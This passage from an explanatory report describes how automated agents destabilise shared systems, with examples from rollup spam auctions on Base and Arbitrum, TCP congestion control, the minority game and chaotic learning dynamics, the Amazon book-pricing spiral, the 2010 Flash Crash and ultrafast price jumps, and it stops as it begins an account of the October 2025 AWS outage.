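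After fees on rollups dropped in March 2024, Base raised its capacity in steps. By June 2025 the gas used by probes had grown 184-fold, compared with 11.4-fold for everything else. Some companies that index blockchain data withdrew free access to Base because of the cost. When Base cut its capacity target in June 2025, gas use by probes fell by 34% over the next month and other use fell by 24%, so the cut hurt ordinary users too. Base later raised its minimum fee several times. Between October 2025 and February 2026 the probes' gas use fell by 28%, though the higher fee may not have been the only reason.

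Base already ordered transactions by priority fee, yet many bots didn't bid. Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025) found in *First-Spammed, First-Served* that bots on the main rollups preferred to send duplicate transactions. About 80% of failed transactions were attempted trades, roughly half of them in a single pair of currencies. A bot that has to act just after someone else's trade gains little from a place at the top of the block. Lower down, where many transactions offer no priority fee, the sequencer breaks ties by arrival time, so duplicates again give a bot more chances at the place it wants.

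### Selling a head start on Arbitrum

Arbitrum, another large rollup, used to take transactions in order of arrival. On 17 April 2025 it began auctioning a head start under a scheme called Timeboost. Bots submitted sealed bids for each minute, and the highest bidder won sole use of an express lane and paid the second-highest bid. Everyone else's transactions waited an extra 200 milliseconds. In the forum discussion of the original proposal, *Constitutional AIP*, the developers said they wanted to capture some of the bots' profits for Arbitrum and reduce the spam that came from racing.

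Early results suggest that auctioning priority on Arbitrum reduced spam and raised revenue. To measure spam, Capponi and Zhu counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other in the two months before the change and the two months after. Relative to four other blockchains, duplicates on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the platform's revenue from auctions and failed duplicates rose by a similar amount. This comparison may exaggerate the fall because spam on Base, one of the four, was still growing as Base added capacity. But in data from Arbitrum alone, duplicates still fell by roughly 36–44% after adjusting for trading volume and fees.

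*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) is much more critical. It covers 494,608 auctions up to April 2026. Three firms, Selini Capital, Wintermute and Kairos, won 99.74% of them. About 30% of the 48.5 million transactions in the express lane failed, and Messias and Torres conclude that Timeboost had moved spam there from the ordinary queue. The failure rate across the whole chain fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%.

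Both findings can be right. A bot may send fewer identical copies and still fail often because the price has moved or another trade was executed first. The findings also cover different periods, and the worst failures came after Capponi and Zhu's data end.

Kairos was a reseller. It won minutes in the express lane and charged other firms for each transaction they sent through it. In February 2026 it added a service for trades between Arbitrum and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges, which was what Selini and Wintermute mainly did. Both began to use Kairos and bid less against it. In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so losing a strong rival bidder can lower the price a lot. A firm that values a minute at $40 pays $30 if its rival bids $30, but only $5 if the rival stays away and the next bid is $5. The average price of a minute fell from between $10 and $30 to less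 than $6. About 41% of Kairos's transactions failed. In one block, four of six failed when they ran one after another, but all six worked when Messias and Torres reran them separately.

Arbitrum tried to fix the auction before abandoning it. From late April 2026, it reset the minimum bid every minute in response to the market, according to *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* by Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum.

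### Ten auctions in place of one on Base

In July 2025, Base began running its priority fee auction every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) compared 3,032 addresses used by arbitrage bots with 8,053 equally busy addresses that weren't competing for priority. The bots' average priority fee fell by 59% relative to the comparison group.

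Theory predicts a fall because there is less to win in each auction. The distance a price typically moves grows with the square root of time, and the profit from correcting an outdated price grows with the square of that distance, so the usual profit is proportional to the length of the auction. Sudden jumps in price are an exception, since they are just as large in a short auction. When only one bot wanted the trade, the winning bid hardly changed, at 0.177 gwei before and 0.164 after, but the extra that bots paid when they had rivals shrank.

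The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Anchuri and colleagues chose the bots partly for their high bids, and unusually high bids tend to fall even without the change. When they chose bots using only data from before the change, the drop was about two-thirds as large. They could not establish whether shorter auctions caused more or fewer transactions to fail.

Speed still decides some contests. According to Base's documentation, the sequencer keeps accepting transactions while it fills each 200-millisecond slot, so a high bid can arrive too late to go ahead of a lower one. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that this happened in at most 5.4–6.6% of contested opportunities, or 1.9–2.7% by value. They work at Offchain Labs, which was proposing a similar auction for Arbitrum, but the data are public, so others can check the result.

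### Arbitrum's vote of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Arbitrum's token holders voted to replace Timeboost with a priority fee auction. Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* gives the same date for the switch. Offchain Labs (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, argued that bidding in advance for a whole minute of express-lane access required special software and had kept most firms out. It also expected collusion to be harder when bots bid on every transaction. It wanted to attract market makers that need to update their prices cheaply and often, which they could hardly do while another firm controlled the express lane.

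One trader in the discussion thought that capital was a bigger obstacle than software. A firm with more capital can make more trades in its minute of priority, so the minute is worth more to it, and a small firm can't sensibly outbid it. Auctioning each transaction separately lets the small firm bid only for the trades it can afford.

Under the new rule, the sequencer sorts transactions by priority fee every 125 milliseconds and breaks ties by arrival time. Bots can't see one another's pending bids, so they can't respond to them as the Ethereum bots did in 2018. Transactions left over from one round are ranked in the next as if they had bid more, at no extra charge, so that ordinary users don't wait indefinitely. Offchain Labs can set rounds anywhere from 25 to 250 milliseconds. Very short rounds would bring back the speed race, because few bids would arrive in the same round.

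### Who receives the money

A priority fee moves money from a bot to whoever runs the chain, so society loses little. A failed duplicate transaction also pays a fee, but it uses computation that someone else could have had, and building a faster connection takes equipment and engineers' time. The rules differ most in how they divide the bots' spending between payments and waste. Under open bidding, bots spent much of their money on priority fees and some on failed transactions. Where transactions were processed in order of arrival and block space was cheap, they spent more on duplicates. Arbitrum's auction turned part of that spending back into payments, until the main bidders found a cheaper way to share the express lane.

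Platforms also differ in how much of the arbitrage revenue they collect. In the discussion of Arbitrum's vote, Entropy, a group that had studied the question with Offchain Labs, compared the shares collected from arbitrage completed within a single transaction. As of March 2026, Ethereum's sealed auctions captured 28.83% of this revenue, Base's priority fees 7.34% and Timeboost 1.74%. The comparison makes Timeboost look worse than it was because it omits trades with outside exchanges, which were the main use of the express lane. Based on Messias and Torres' totals, the firms that controlled the lane paid Arbitrum about 43% of the arbitrage profits made through it, but most arbitrage didn't go through the lane.

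Bots have competed on whatever each rule rewarded, including fees, copies, location and the capital to fill a minute with trades. Arbitrum's new rule rewards the bot that best judges what a trade is worth, and early information helps bots judge that. The September vote also covered *[Constitutional] AIP Fast Feed*, a plan to sell subscribers an earlier view of transactions after the sequencer orders them. A day's access starts at $17, and the price rises with demand.

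## When does fast learning make shared capacity unstable?

The bots that flood a blockchain with duplicate transactions are racing for a prize, but agents can also overload a shared resource without trying to be first, because each adjusts to what the others did a moment ago. Every adjustment changes the load the others see next, which creates a feedback loop. Whether the load settles or swings more and more widely depends mainly on how strongly the whole group reacts and how old its information is.

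### The internet's collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the flow of data between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to the software that computers used to send data.

A computer sends data in packets, and the receiver acknowledges them. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. On a busy network packets wait in queues, so the timer can run out while a packet is still on its way. The sender then adds a duplicate to the queue, waiting times grow, and more timers run out. Jacobson and Karels calculated that at 75% of capacity round-trip times could vary by a factor of sixteen, while the recommended timer worked only at loads up to about 30%.

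The fix was a better timer and a new rule for how much to send. Each sender limits the number of packets it has in transit. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves that limit. Otherwise it raises the limit by at most one packet per round trip. Most networks damaged fewer than 1% of packets, so a missing packet nearly always meant that a queue had overflowed. The network gives no signal when capacity is free, so senders have to keep testing for more room.

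Jacobson and Karels also considered raising the limit by a percentage each time, but concluded that traffic would then oscillate wildly. A queue fills quickly and drains slowly, and percentage growth is so fast that senders inevitably overshoot.

Later designs detect congestion earlier. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits TCP Vegas, a 1994 system, with first using rising delay as a signal, since delay grows before any packet is lost.

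### How the rule equalises shares

Suppose two senders share a link that carries 100 packets per round trip. A sends 80 and B sends 20. When the link overflows, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then raises its rate by one packet every round trip until they reach 65 and 35, when the link is full again. The gap between them has fallen from 60 to 30, and the next halving will reduce it to 15. The shares converge because equal increases leave the gap unchanged and each halving cuts it in half, so neither sender needs information about the other's rate.

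*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) proved that senders who raise their rates by a fixed amount and halve them during congestion converge to equal shares from any starting point. The gap between their rates would never close if they subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, and the ratio between their rates would never change if they used percentages for both increases and decreases.

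Under this rule, the total load keeps oscillating around the target. Larger adjustments bring the load to the target sooner but make it overshoot by more. The proof assumes that all senders receive the same signal and respond at the same time, so the shares may not end up exactly equal when signals arrive at different times.

### When cheating pays

Halving on loss is voluntary, since each computer runs its own software. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) used theory and simulation to study what would happen if every sender tuned the rule to its own advantage. The Nash equilibrium was reasonably efficient when senders recovered from losses with an older method, Reno, and queues were simple, but very inefficient when they used a newer method, SACK. SACK lets a sender recover smoothly after losing several packets at once, which removes much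 of the penalty for sending too many.

Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, give the payoff in the SACK case. If a sender adds α packets per round trip, the others together add A, and the link's capacity is c, the sender receives

c × α/(A + α)

If ten senders share a link with a capacity of 100 and each adds one packet, each receives 10. If one adds two packets instead, it receives about 18. If all ten add two, each again receives 10 at best, and the link overflows more often. Every sender gains by raising α further, whatever the others do, so in this model the senders end up not holding back at all.

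That hasn't happened, although SACK spread widely. Christin and colleagues suggest that changing the software takes effort and that the gain is small. With n senders, a sender that can raise α by at most K gains at most c × K/n, so with 1,000 senders one extra packet gains a sender less than 0.1% of the link. But the same change nearly doubles the sender's speed, which makes it tempting for anyone who can do it with little effort. Their explanation may therefore fit people who never touch their network settings better than it fits agents that write software.

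Network operators can also remove the incentive to send selfishly. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* shows that the result of selfish sending depends crucially on how switches choose which packets to serve. Akella and colleagues found that a simple rule, built on a scheme called CHOKe, was enough to restore efficiency. In CHOKe, a router compares each arriving packet with a random one from the queue and discards both if they come from the same sender. The heaviest sender's packets are the most likely to match, so that sender loses the most packets.

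Selfish choices do not always lead to collapse. In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) modelled competition between CUBIC, a widely used rule for setting how fast to send data, and BBR, a newer one from Google that often gets more bandwidth. BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it, so they predict a stable mixture in which no sender gains by switching.

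### A bar with too few seats

Network senders adjust how much capacity they use, but in other contests an agent can only take a place or stay away. In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described such a problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Everyone would like to go on a given night if no more than 60% of the group turns up, but they decide separately, without consulting one another. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

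Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* simplified this in 1997 into the minority game. An odd number of players, say 1,001, each choose side A or side B, and those on the smaller side win. At best 500 players win, and at worst only one does. Players know only which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record of those rounds. With M = 3 there are eight possible records and 256 possible tables. Each player gets a few tables at random, keeps score of how each would have done, and follows the one with the highest score.

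The players are selfish, yet in these simulations the two sides stayed closer to equal as memory rose from 6 rounds to 10. Longer memory helps only up to a point. *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs* reports that the winning groups are largest at a critical amount of information. Below that amount, according to *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space*, the game is in a "maladaptive phase", where the record contains nothing the players' strategies can use to predict the next winning side.

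When Challet and Zhang gave each player more strategy tables, from two up to nine, players switched between them more often and generally won less. A player switched as soon as another table was one point ahead. Requiring a larger lead would avoid some of the harm, an early hint that learners can react too readily.

Similarity among the players was even more harmful. In one version of the game, a copy of the best player regularly replaced the worst. The population improved over time if one of the copy's tables was changed at random, but exact copies eventually filled the game with clones, and attendance then swung so widely that most of the possible wins were lost.

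### Why coin flips are hard to beat

Suppose three agents each want a resource that can serve one of them per round, and each asks for it with probability 1/3, independently of the others. The possible results are:

| Agents that ask | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 8/27 |
| One | 12/27 |
| Two | 6/27 |
| Three | 1/27 |

Overload occurs in 7 of 27 cases, or 25.9% of rounds. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this rate as a baseline for judging language models, which often did worse. In general, N agents sharing a capacity of C each ask with probability C/N, so average demand equals capacity.

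When agents ask less often, they cause fewer overloads but leave the resource idle more. If each asks with probability 1/5, overload falls to 10.4% of rounds, but nobody asks in 51.2%, compared with 29.6% at a probability of 1/3. The chance that exactly one agent asks is 3p(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/3. Three agents that act independently and all use the same probability can therefore fill the single place at most 44.4% of the time. Taking turns would fill it every time, but each agent's choice would then have to depend on the others', through communication, a shared schedule or a convention learned from past rounds.

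Somebody also has to impose the baseline, because it isn't a Nash equilibrium under Mori and Johnson's payoffs. An agent wins a point if it asks and there is no overload, or if it stays away and there is one. Otherwise it loses a point. If the other two agents ask with probability 1/3, an agent wins 4/9 of the time by asking and only 1/9 of the time by staying away, so it gains by asking every round. Independent agents are indifferent between the two only when all of them ask half the time, and then half of all rounds are overloaded. As in congestion control, each agent has a reason to break a rule that works well for the group.

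### How shared reasoning makes demand swing

Coin flips work because the agents' errors partly cancel. If some ask when they shouldn't, others probably stay away. Correlated behaviour, in which agents tend to do the same thing at the same time, makes their errors add up instead. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are always identical. Mori and Johnson give the variance of total demand as

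N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 agents each request the resource half the time and choose independently, the variance of total demand is 25, so demand typically strays about 5 from its average of 50. If the correlation ρ between agents' choices is only 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large and demand strays by about 16.5. With a capacity of 60, independent agents overload the resource in about 2% of rounds, while the correlated agents overload it in roughly a quarter, if their demand approximately follows a bell curve. The effect grows with N, so a correlation too small to notice between two agents can cause most of the variation in total demand among a thousand.

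Correlation can make overloads much larger without making them much more frequent. If capacity is exactly 50, independent agents exceed it in 46% of rounds and perfectly correlated agents in 50%. Independent agents usually exceed it by only a few requests, while perfectly correlated agents exceed it by far more because they all make requests at once.

Agents can become correlated without communicating if they use the same model, or if they see the same recent history and draw the same conclusion from it. Sharing a deterministic rule is dangerous because the same history leads every agent to the same choice. Mori and Johnson point out that sharing a random rule is harmless as long as each agent randomizes independently.

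### When a correction becomes too large

Agents that all react to the same information can still reach a stable state if their reactions are small enough. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) calculates how small they must be in a model where a very large group repeatedly divides itself between two routes. The cost of a route, such as its delay, is proportional to the number of agents on it. Let x be the share of agents on the first route and b the share at which both routes cost the same. The split at b is the Nash equilibrium, since no agent gains by switching, and in this model it also gives the lowest total cost.

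The agents learn by multiplicative weights, a common method in machine learning. Each agent keeps a weight for each route and chooses in proportion to the weights. After every round it multiplies each weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, so the costlier route loses more. The number ε is the learning step. For the group as a whole, this gives

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

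where x' is the share on the first route in the next round. With costs in suitable units and a total demand of N, a equals N × ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is close to N × ε when the step is small. Doubling the number of agents therefore has the same effect as roughly doubling the speed at which each one learns.

To see when the equilibrium is stable, rewrite the rule in terms of the ratio between the two shares:

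x'/(1 − x') = x/(1 − x) × exp(−a(x − b))

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction, so each round subtracts a(x − b) from ln(x/(1 − x)). Suppose that x is above b by a small amount d. Near b, a change of d in the share changes the logarithm by d/(b(1 − b)). The logarithm therefore starts d/(b(1 − b)) too high, and the update lowers it by a × d. Converting back to shares, the next error is

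d × (1 − a·b(1 − b))

The quantity a·b(1 − b) measures how strongly the whole group responds to an error. At 1, the group corrects a small error almost exactly. At 1.5, it overshoots, leaving an error half as large in the opposite direction, which shrinks again in the next round. Above 2, the new error is larger than the old one, so the equilibrium is unstable.

If the two routes are equally good, b is 0.5 and b(1 − b) is 0.25, so the limit is a = 8. The table shows the share on the first route when it starts at 0.6.

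| Round | a = 4 | a = 7 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.427 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.810 |

At a = 7 the swings die out. At a = 10 they grow until the share alternates between about 0.145 and 0.855, and total cost is about 50% higher than with an even split. As a rises further, nearly all the agents take the same route in one round and switch to the other in the next, and total cost approaches twice the even-split level.

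A system can work well for years and then become unstable only because more agents have joined. With a learning step of 1%, two equal routes become unstable when demand passes about 796 units. Cutting the step to 0.1% raises the limit to about 7,996 units.

### Chaos and misleading averages

Chotibut and colleagues prove that, with two equal routes, almost every starting point leads to the two-value cycle once a is above 8. When the routes are unequal, with b at 0.7, the equilibrium loses its stability at about a = 9.5. As a grows further, the share first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and later becomes chaotic.

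They prove that chaos, in Li and Yorke's sense, exists for every b other than 0.5 once a is large enough. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay together. Cycles of every length also exist. The proof doesn't establish that a typical starting point behaves this way, and some values of a above the first instability still lead to a regular cycle.

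They also prove that the average of x over time always converges to b, even in the chaotic cases. At a = 10 with equal routes, the average of 0.145 and 0.855 is exactly 0.5. An operator who looked only at average load would see two balanced routes while the agents' cost was 50% higher than necessary. The extra cost is proportional to the variance of x, so the operator would have to look at how load varies from round to round.

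*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) found cycles and chaos with only two agents. In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) extended the results to a much larger family of learning rules. They also found games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, and the starting point determines which one the group reaches. In such a game, a system that has been steady for a long time may not return to its steady state after a large disturbance.

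Shrinking the learning step over time eventually stops the swings if the number of agents is fixed, but Chotibut and colleagues show that this can take impractically long when the group is large. If demand grows with the square root of time while the step shrinks by the same factor, *a* stays constant and the swings never stop.

### Staggered updates and old information

In the basic model, all agents update simultaneously, use the same step size and know exactly what each route cost in the last round. Chotibut and colleagues extend parts of the analysis to more routes, other cost curves and agents that differ from one another, but real agents rarely update simultaneously. If a random quarter of them adjust in each round, the group's response near the equilibrium is a quarter as strong. At a = 10 with equal routes, it falls from 2.5 to about 0.6, and the swings disappear. Staggered updates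 can therefore stabilise a group without making any agent learn more slowly.

Old information makes the system less stable. If agents react to the load of one round earlier, the same calculation near the equilibrium gives a limit on a·b(1 − b) of 1 instead of 2. If their information is ten rounds old, the limit is about 0.15. Running the whole system twice as fast changes only the time between swings. Machine speed matters when agents adjust faster than load reports arrive. If a report takes 10 milliseconds to arrive and agents adjust every millisecond, they make ten corrections before they see the effect of the first. The internet's rule avoids this by tying each sender's adjustments to the round trip, so a sender with slow feedback also changes its speed slowly.

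There is little evidence from outside the model. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo and others of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights and a related method failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choices. Both methods are still simple learners, whereas an agent that could recognise a two-round cycle would choose the route that was about to empty. The swings would shrink if a few agents did this, but if all of them did it at once, they would crowd onto that route together.

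## How does a small disturbance become a crash within seconds?

In the routing model, corrections that were too strong shifted the load back and forth between the two sides. Agents can also push each other further in the same direction, so that a price keeps moving that way instead of swinging. Two booksellers' pricing programs did this on Amazon in the spring of 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen watched them day by day and described what happened in the blog post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database has archived.

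The book was *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, which would explain the markup.

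Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and three rounds doubled them. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the second seller's program lowered its price to $134.97 in response. From there, prices would take about 51 days to return to the peak under the same two rules.

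Engineers call this multiplier the loop gain. Each trip around the loop multiplies a change by the gain g, so a change of size d becomes d × gⁿ after n rounds. When g is below 1, the changes die out, and if they accumulate, they add up to d/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 then doubles the original disturbance, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. When g is above 1, the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as a price cap, an empty account or a person.

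Neither bookseller's rule was dangerous alone. The spiral was slow because the programs ran only once a day. Programs that responded to each other every millisecond would complete 51 rounds in about a twentieth of a second.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American stock index futures fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered within the next ten. According to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), its staff and that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released joint findings that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main narrative and adds its own analysis of the trades. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by SEC adviser Berman (2010), explains how the regulators reconstructed the events.

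The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 worth about $50,000 at the time. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 of these contracts to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Fast traders and other intermediaries were among the first buyers. They normally hold contracts only briefly, so they soon resold them, often to one another. This repeated resale raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's program set its pace by volume, so it sold faster.

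In a simplified calculation, each contract the program sells changes hands R times within a minute, counting the first sale, and so adds 0.09R contracts to the program's target for the next minute. The loop gain is therefore 0.09R. If R is 6, the gain is 0.54, and the program sells a little more than twice as fast as it would without this feedback. If R is above about 11, the gain exceeds 1 and the program's sales would keep growing.

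Meanwhile, the buyers were disappearing. Berman gives the number of contracts that buyers were offering to take at any price, which had been shrinking all day:

| Time in New York | Contracts wanted by buyers |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | about 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | fewer than 50,000 |
| 2:40 | 15,000 |
| About 2:45 | about 1,000 |

Bids near the current price stayed plentiful for most of the afternoon. The spread stayed narrow even as the price fell, so a trader who judged the market by its spread would have missed the danger.

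At 2:45:28, when the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, the exchange's computer stopped trading for five seconds. This safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, so each sale can push the price down and trigger the next. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price for the restart. The price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program sold roughly half its contracts after the pause, while the price was recovering, so the size of the sale alone can't explain the fall.

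### Why individual shares fell further

Other traders had spread the fall in futures prices to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares to offset them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures trading had resumed.

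When the SEC's staff asked trading firms over the summer why they had stopped buying, the firms said their systems had hit limits on positions, risk and losses. They also couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the prices were correct. Each withdrawal was prudent for the firm, but it left fewer bids for the next seller and gave the remaining firms more reason to leave. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, although Berman estimated that about $25 million of buying at the higher price would have been enough to prevent the further fall.

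CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed instead to the New York Stock Exchange, which had slowed trading in some falling shares. Orders then went to other venues that had fewer buyers and may not have coordinated with the pause. Berman's interviews don't support this as the main cause, since most of the firms that had withdrawn said the pauses hadn't interfered with their routing. Both accounts come from interested parties, because CME ran the market where the fall began and the firms had reason to describe their withdrawal as caution.

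### Did fast traders cause the fall?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based only on their behaviour before the crash. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors who were selling sold about 30,000 more contracts than those who were buying bought, far more than the two groups of intermediaries could absorb. The study draws on a theory by Huang and Wang, in which such an imbalance is enough to cause a crash even without bad news, because market makers find it too expensive to keep spare capacity for rare waves of selling.

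The fast traders also behaved normally. From second to second, their buying and selling bore the same statistical relation to price changes as on earlier days, while the relation changed for the slower market makers. But the fast traders' usual strategy could still do harm. On ordinary days they tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. Shortly before the halt they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. That was far fewer than the fund's 35,000, but it was a lot for a market that had only about a thousand bids left.

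Berman found a similar pattern in shares. In the 15 minutes before 2:45, the programs of 17 fast trading firms went from neutral to net selling, roughly in line with everyone else. He concluded that these firms hadn't started the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down". The evidence fits the view that fast traders amplified the crash better than the stronger claims that they caused it or merely passed it on.

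It is unclear how much high-speed traders amplified the 2010 Flash Crash. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the way trades and prices moved together. Their records omit orders that never traded, and so don't show who withdrew bids. Other researchers emphasize different factors. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the futures and the matching fund may have broken down, and Easley and colleagues found abnormal order flow hours before the fall.

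### Price jumps that nobody can interrupt

The Flash Crash lasted long enough for people to take part, at least by switching their systems off. Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 jumps in share prices from 2006 to 2011 that were too short for people to take part. They counted a jump only if the price changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds and moved at least ten times in one direction without reversing. Rises were about as common as falls, and shorter events were far more common than longer ones.

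The sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size always cuts the number of events by the same factor. Price moves over longer periods often follow such a law. It quickly stopped fitting once the sample included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. Johnson and colleagues interpret these durations as the limits below which people can no longer influence the price. They suggest that the limit is lower for falls because most traders own shares and react to a loss as fast as they can.

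Their explanation is crowding, and their model is a relative of the minority game. If its N traders remember the last m price movements, there are 2ᵐ⁺¹ effectively different strategies. With far more strategies than traders, few traders share one, their orders partly cancel, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling grows as the square root of N. With fewer strategies than traders, everyone who uses the same strategy acts as a block, and the imbalance grows in proportion to N. The lower bound in that case, when each trader has two strategies to choose from, is

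σ = N × √(1 − 2⁻²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾) / √(3 × 2ᵐ⁺¹)

| Traders | Typical imbalance, 16 strategies (m = 3) | Typical imbalance, 16,384 strategies (m = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 144 | 31 |

Ten times as many traders make the imbalance ten times as large when strategies are scarce, but only about three times as large when strategies are plentiful. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami release accompanying the study, Johnson calls the blocks "cyber mobs". In the model, adding traders whose strategies are opposite to the popular ones should shrink the jumps about tenfold.

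Johnson and colleagues apply the model to the market by assuming that fast traders have few strategies to choose from. They reason that a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and use little memory, but they did not observe the programs.

*To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) examines half a second of trading in shares of Suncor, an energy company. Delayed reports of earlier trades arrived in three bunches, and each time the price changed course a few milliseconds later. Johnson thinks programs relying on the slow reports mistook each bunch for a burst of new activity and traded on it. The example covers only one share on one afternoon, but it shows how a common delay could synchronise programs that have no strategy in common.

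### A single order and a thin market

A single trader can cause a jump of this kind. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied the events in the four most volatile months of the same period and attributed them to the rules for trading across many exchanges. American rules protected only the best quote on each exchange. A trader could use an intermarket sweep order to take those quotes and then keep trading at successively worse prices on a single exchange.

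Suppose a trader has 1,000 shares to sell. Exchange A has a bid for 100 shares at $10.00 and its next bids at $9.90. Exchange B has a bid for 100 at $9.99 and another for 5,000 at $9.98. The trader sells 100 shares to the best bid on B and sends the other 900 to A, where 800 of them sell at $9.90. The price on A has dropped 1%, although buyers on B would have paid $9.98. If A's bids had been spread over a dozen prices on the way down, this one order would have produced a dozen trades at successively lower prices and met Johnson's selection rule without any other program reacting.

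Many mini flash crashes seem to come from a single order. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* that in at least 60% of them, one market order, an order to trade at whatever price is available, caused the largest part of the move. Such orders became more likely during the financial crisis. That may also explain why the ten shares with the most jumps in Johnson's data all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues had compared this pattern to tiny cracks in a fuselage before it breaks.

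Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis for 100 heavily traded shares in each of two later years, counting 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back their shares. The largest price jumps tended to come with little trading volume, and the spread widened before the event began. Henrichs and colleagues infer that cancelled orders leave a brief gap in the order book and that the next market order executes at a price beyond it. A person could set off such a jump as easily as a program could. Events clustered just after the market opened and just after it closed, when many traders cancel orders and few are left to react.

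Recovery varied more than the term "flash crash" suggests. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after one trade, but fewer than 40% recovered fully within 100 trades. In the later data, too, most prices at first stayed near the extreme they had reached, and the first 50 to 100 trades determined how far they would recover.

The evidence now favours thin order books over chains of reactions as the cause of most ultrafast events, though it doesn't rule out crowding, where many programs follow similar rules. Something has to make traders cancel their orders at the same time, and those similar rules might be the reason. Henrichs and colleagues had data only on the best quotes and completed trades, so they couldn't see who cancelled.

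### The cloud outage of October 2025

Automated processes can also bring down a system when they belong to one company and share a goal. On 19 October 2025, a fault in northern Virginia began to disrupt Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other businesses, and its effects lasted more than 14 hours. The fullest account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, comes from AWS, the company responsible, but it is detailed and unflattering.

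DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Because the right addresses change constantly, one AWS program keeps writing new plans for the address book. Three others, called Enactors, apply the plans independently so that the work continues if one fails.

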